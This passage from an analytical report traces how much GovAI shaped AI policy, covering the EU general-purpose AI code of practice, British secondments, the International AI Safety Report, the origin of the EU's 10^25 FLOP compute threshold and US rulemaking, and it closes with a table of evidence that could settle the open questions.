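The clearest example of GovAI's work in policy is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, whose drafting began in October 2024. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, appointed chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. The chairs and vice-chairs had to be independent experts, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*.

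Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the fourth group, which Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired. The other vice-chair was Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who had co-written a paper on AI ethics boards with GovAI's Jonas Schuett. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) lists the group's subject as "governance risk mitigation for systemic risk", which meant how a company should organise itself to control the most serious dangers, such as by deciding which managers are responsible for them. Other groups dealt with copyright and transparency, with finding and assessing risks, and with technical safeguards.

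In its questions and answers on the final version, the European Commission describes the chairs and vice-chairs as the people who wrote the code. The three groups on systemic risk combined their work in a single chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025 with Anderljung's name on the title page.

The final chapter covers much of what the fourth group was set up to address. Signatories promise to assign internal responsibility for systemic risk, report serious incidents and keep records for the AI Office. The March 2025 draft also had separate commitments on outside assessors and on protecting employees who raise concerns. The final text moved both subjects into other provisions, where they are less prominent.

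Nobody outside the process can tell which sentences Anderljung wrote. Nine people led the three groups, and the European Commission counted around 1,000 participants in the consultations, including developers and national governments. The drafters were also working out the details of duties already in the Act. In the first draft, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues said they had not had enough time to write detailed proposals, so many of the details came from later rounds, when companies were also commenting.

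The code matters because most leading developers accepted it. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter applies to only 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and these include the companies GovAI most wants to reach. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying duties with fines on 2 August 2026.

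GovAI also had smaller roles in Brussels. Some of its staff gave expert opinions on the Act's scope through the Commission's Joint Research Centre. These opinions could have affected which companies the Act covers, but GovAI's annual reports do not describe their content. In 2025 Alan Chan began contributing to a second code, on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

### Britain

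GovAI has had closer contact with the British government than with any other, but its influence is less visible in British law than in law elsewhere. Before he led GovAI's policy work, Anderljung worked on secondment at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government. In 2024 some of his colleagues went on secondment to the technology department and the AI Security Institute. People on secondment have formal roles, but they follow the host's priorities. The annual reports do not describe what these people worked on, so an outsider cannot connect any British decision to them.

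GovAI and the AI Security Institute have published joint research on safety cases. The institute's researchers helped write the safety case template for cyberattacks, so a government body clearly found the approach worth its time. But the institute may have interested GovAI in safety cases rather than the other way round. No British law requires an AI developer to write a safety case.

In November 2024 the two organisations also held their conference on safety frameworks, three months before the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due. GovAI reports that the participants agreed in several areas, but doesn't say whether any company changed its framework as a result.

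GovAI also organised meetings about decisions the government was expected to make. In May 2024 it discussed compute governance at a roundtable with Chatham House, the foreign policy institute. On 10 October 2024 it held a workshop with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on the government's coming proposals for a frontier AI law, which still had not passed two years later. These meetings show that GovAI could bring the right people together, which it needed to do to have influence, but they don't show that it influenced policy.

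### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues list Sam Manning of GovAI among the 33 writers of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, not counting the chair. GovAI was also one of about 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the draft, and Garfinkel, Anderljung and Chan were among several dozen informal reviewers.

GovAI's wider network was much better represented than its staff. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, is listed as independent, but he had joined GovAI as a research manager in 2024. At least 11 of the 33 writers, including Clare and Manning, are also named as authors in GovAI's list of its 2024 outputs. This is a loose connection, because GovAI's staff wrote only a small part of some of those papers. The number may be higher, because the list shortens the longest author lists.

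The network did not control the report, whose writers also included Sayash Kapoor and whose senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan. Both were Princeton researchers who had argued against licensing and against GovAI's view of open models. Because the report recommends no policies, Manning and his former colleagues could affect only which evidence it gave governments and how it described that evidence.

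### Where the EU's compute threshold came from

People sometimes credit GovAI with the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a Grenoble researcher's analysis of the December 2023 political deal, states that the "Center for AI Governance" introduced the idea of regulating capable models by their compute. Its footnote cites a 2022 study of how quickly training compute had grown, which did not propose a legal threshold.

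Comparing dates is a better test. Negotiators from the European Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the Commission settled the rule in the last weeks of 2023. The table shows the legislative record alongside the papers by GovAI researchers and their co-authors. It includes Google because the company sent negotiators a paper objecting to the idea.

| Date | Event | Training compute |
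|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament votes for duties on all foundation models | No threshold |
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* appears | 10^26, as an example |
| Summer 2023 | Trager and colleagues propose certifying states | 10^24, as an example |
| October 2023 | Google tells negotiators that compute criteria are unsuitable | No figure |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs his executive order | 10^26 |
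| 28 November 2023 | The Council's presidency proposes a compromise | 10^26 |
| 7 December 2023 | Press reports describe a new compromise | 10^25 |
| 2024 | GovAI researchers publish their main papers on compute | They discuss the existing figures |
| 13 June 2024 | The Parliament and the Council adopt the Act | 10^25 |

GovAI's best-known work on thresholds, by Heim and Koessler and by Sastry and colleagues, came out after the deal, so it cannot be the source of the figure. Of the two papers published before the deal, one used a number ten times higher than the final figure and the other a number ten times lower. Compute criteria were already under discussion by October, since Google (2023) was arguing against them.

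The best evidence for some GovAI influence is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency wrote for national governments on 28 November. It set the compute threshold at 10^26, the example figure in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and gave no source for the number. But Biden had used 10^26 four weeks earlier, and an official looking for a precedent would more naturally copy another government than a research paper. The note also proposed a second test of at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which is not in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

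Nine days later the figure had fallen to 10^25, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators had considered values from 10^21 to 10^26. Nobody has published their reasons for choosing 10^25. GPT-4's estimated training compute lay between 10^25 and 10^26, and a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no model then on the market. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, written two days after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) put ChatGPT and Google's Bard near 10^24, below GPT-4 and Gemini. The new threshold therefore covered the strongest models of the time but not the ones just behind them.

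The EU's lower threshold also covered more companies. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many companies, including Mistral in France, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

The dates show that GovAI's research did not produce the EU's figure. GovAI's researchers and their co-authors plausibly helped make training compute the usual way of identifying frontier models in 2023, but the only evidence is the resemblance between their work and the policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) notes that various scholars and AI companies supported the idea.

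### Washington before and after 2025

Biden's executive order resembles GovAI's work more closely than the EU's AI Act does. The order's main threshold was the same as the example threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published less than four months earlier, and it required the kind of reporting that the paper recommended. But eight of the paper's authors worked at AI developers, which were also talking to the White House that summer. The order's drafters could have got the threshold from a company, from GovAI or from a source they all shared.

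After the order, GovAI's main contact with the American government was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had to turn parts of the order into guidance. GovAI joined the consortium attached to NIST's AI Safety Institute and sent three responses to NIST's requests for comment, including one on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. Manning and Anderljung also commented on a Commerce Department plan to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. Anyone can file such comments, so they show only that GovAI tried to influence the rules.

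When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, much of this work lost its legal basis. GovAI continued to work on American policy but on different subjects. It reports that in 2025 its researchers wrote about promoting exports of American AI, whether data centres were cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, and how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs. It also hired two Research Scholars to work on American policy.

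In its AI action plan, published in July 2025, the administration had already told the department to improve its data, and GovAI's researchers proposed ways to do it in the paper on jobs. This may be useful, since officials with a new task often lack the staff to work out the details. In 2023 GovAI's researchers had written about threats that the government had barely begun to regulate, but by 2025 much of their American work started from goals the government had set. GovAI planned to continue this way in 2026, with research on carrying out the action plan and on American competitiveness.

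### Proposals that governments did not adopt

Licensing frontier developers is the best-known idea that governments did not adopt. This is hard to call a defeat for GovAI, because its researchers had treated licensing as something that might become necessary, and by 2024 they were recommending broad principles under close supervision. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 contained no licences, so Brussels was hardly considering the option even before the paper came out.

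GovAI has more clearly failed to get a British regulator. In 2025, after the government had delayed its bill, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman still recommended a regulator for the most advanced AI development, but the government had not acted. GovAI's people had worked inside the relevant department and with its AI institute, which suggests that access to officials makes little difference when ministers don't want to legislate.

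The EU's threshold may become another test of GovAI's influence on policy. GovAI says Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecast of how many models will pass it was meant to inform this kind of regulation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported a year later that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. If the Commission revises it, its explanation will show whether it used the forecast.

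GovAI's researchers have also turned to existing laws, and planned research for 2026 on how companies can comply with the new rules in California, New York and the EU. This is a sensible response, but it makes GovAI's influence harder to judge, because an institute that helps carry out whatever governments enact will always appear close to policy.

### Shaping the options or supplying the words

A sceptic would say that GovAI mostly provided language for decisions that governments had already made. The European Parliament had voted to regulate foundation models a month before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. The final Act's tiers also follow the pattern of the EU's Digital Services Act, so legislators had a model of their own. The code of practice had other sponsors too, including Google, which asked the Commission in October 2023 to draw up a code for the most advanced models with industry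 and AI experts. This is close to what happened. On this reading, Anderljung's appointment shows that the EU needed skilled drafters, and somebody with similar views would have done the job if he had not.

A supporter would answer that the important choices were still open. On 1 December 2023, a week before the deal, France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves with minimal requirements, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on such models. The Parliament had also given up its plan for equal rules on all foundation models and accepted stricter duties for the most powerful, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. *Frontier AI Regulation* had argued for this distinction in July. A law that requires companies to reduce systemic risk without specifying how also leaves a great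 deal to the people who write the details, and GovAI's director of policy was one of them.

The supporter's case is stronger than the sceptic's on the code, where the public record includes a named role and a text that companies have signed, but weaker on compute thresholds and on American policy since 2025. Official papers and testimony could settle much of the remaining disagreement.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | What would count in GovAI's favour |
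|---|---|---|
| Who shaped the governance parts of the EU code? | The fourth group's successive drafts and the comments on each | Provisions that match GovAI's papers and that no company or other institute had already requested |
| Why did the EU choose 10^25? | The Commission's and the Spanish presidency's papers from October to December 2023 | Advice from GovAI in the exchanges over the figure |
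| Where did the American 10^26 come from? | Testimony from the officials who drafted the order | Their confirmation that they took it from the July 2023 paper |
| Did secondments change British policy? | Drafts of the unpublished bill and interviews with host officials | A decision that changed after a secondee's advice |
| Did NIST use GovAI's comments? | NIST's drafts before and after the comments | Changes that only GovAI had asked for |

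Some of this evidence will be hard to get. The Commission's proposal for the tiered rules was not public when negotiators struck the deal. People living in the EU have a legal right to request such papers, though the institutions can withhold some of them. Officials' memories are also unreliable, and former colleagues may give one another too much credit. The comparison with NIST's guidance would be the easiest, because GovAI has published its comments and NIST publishes its drafts.
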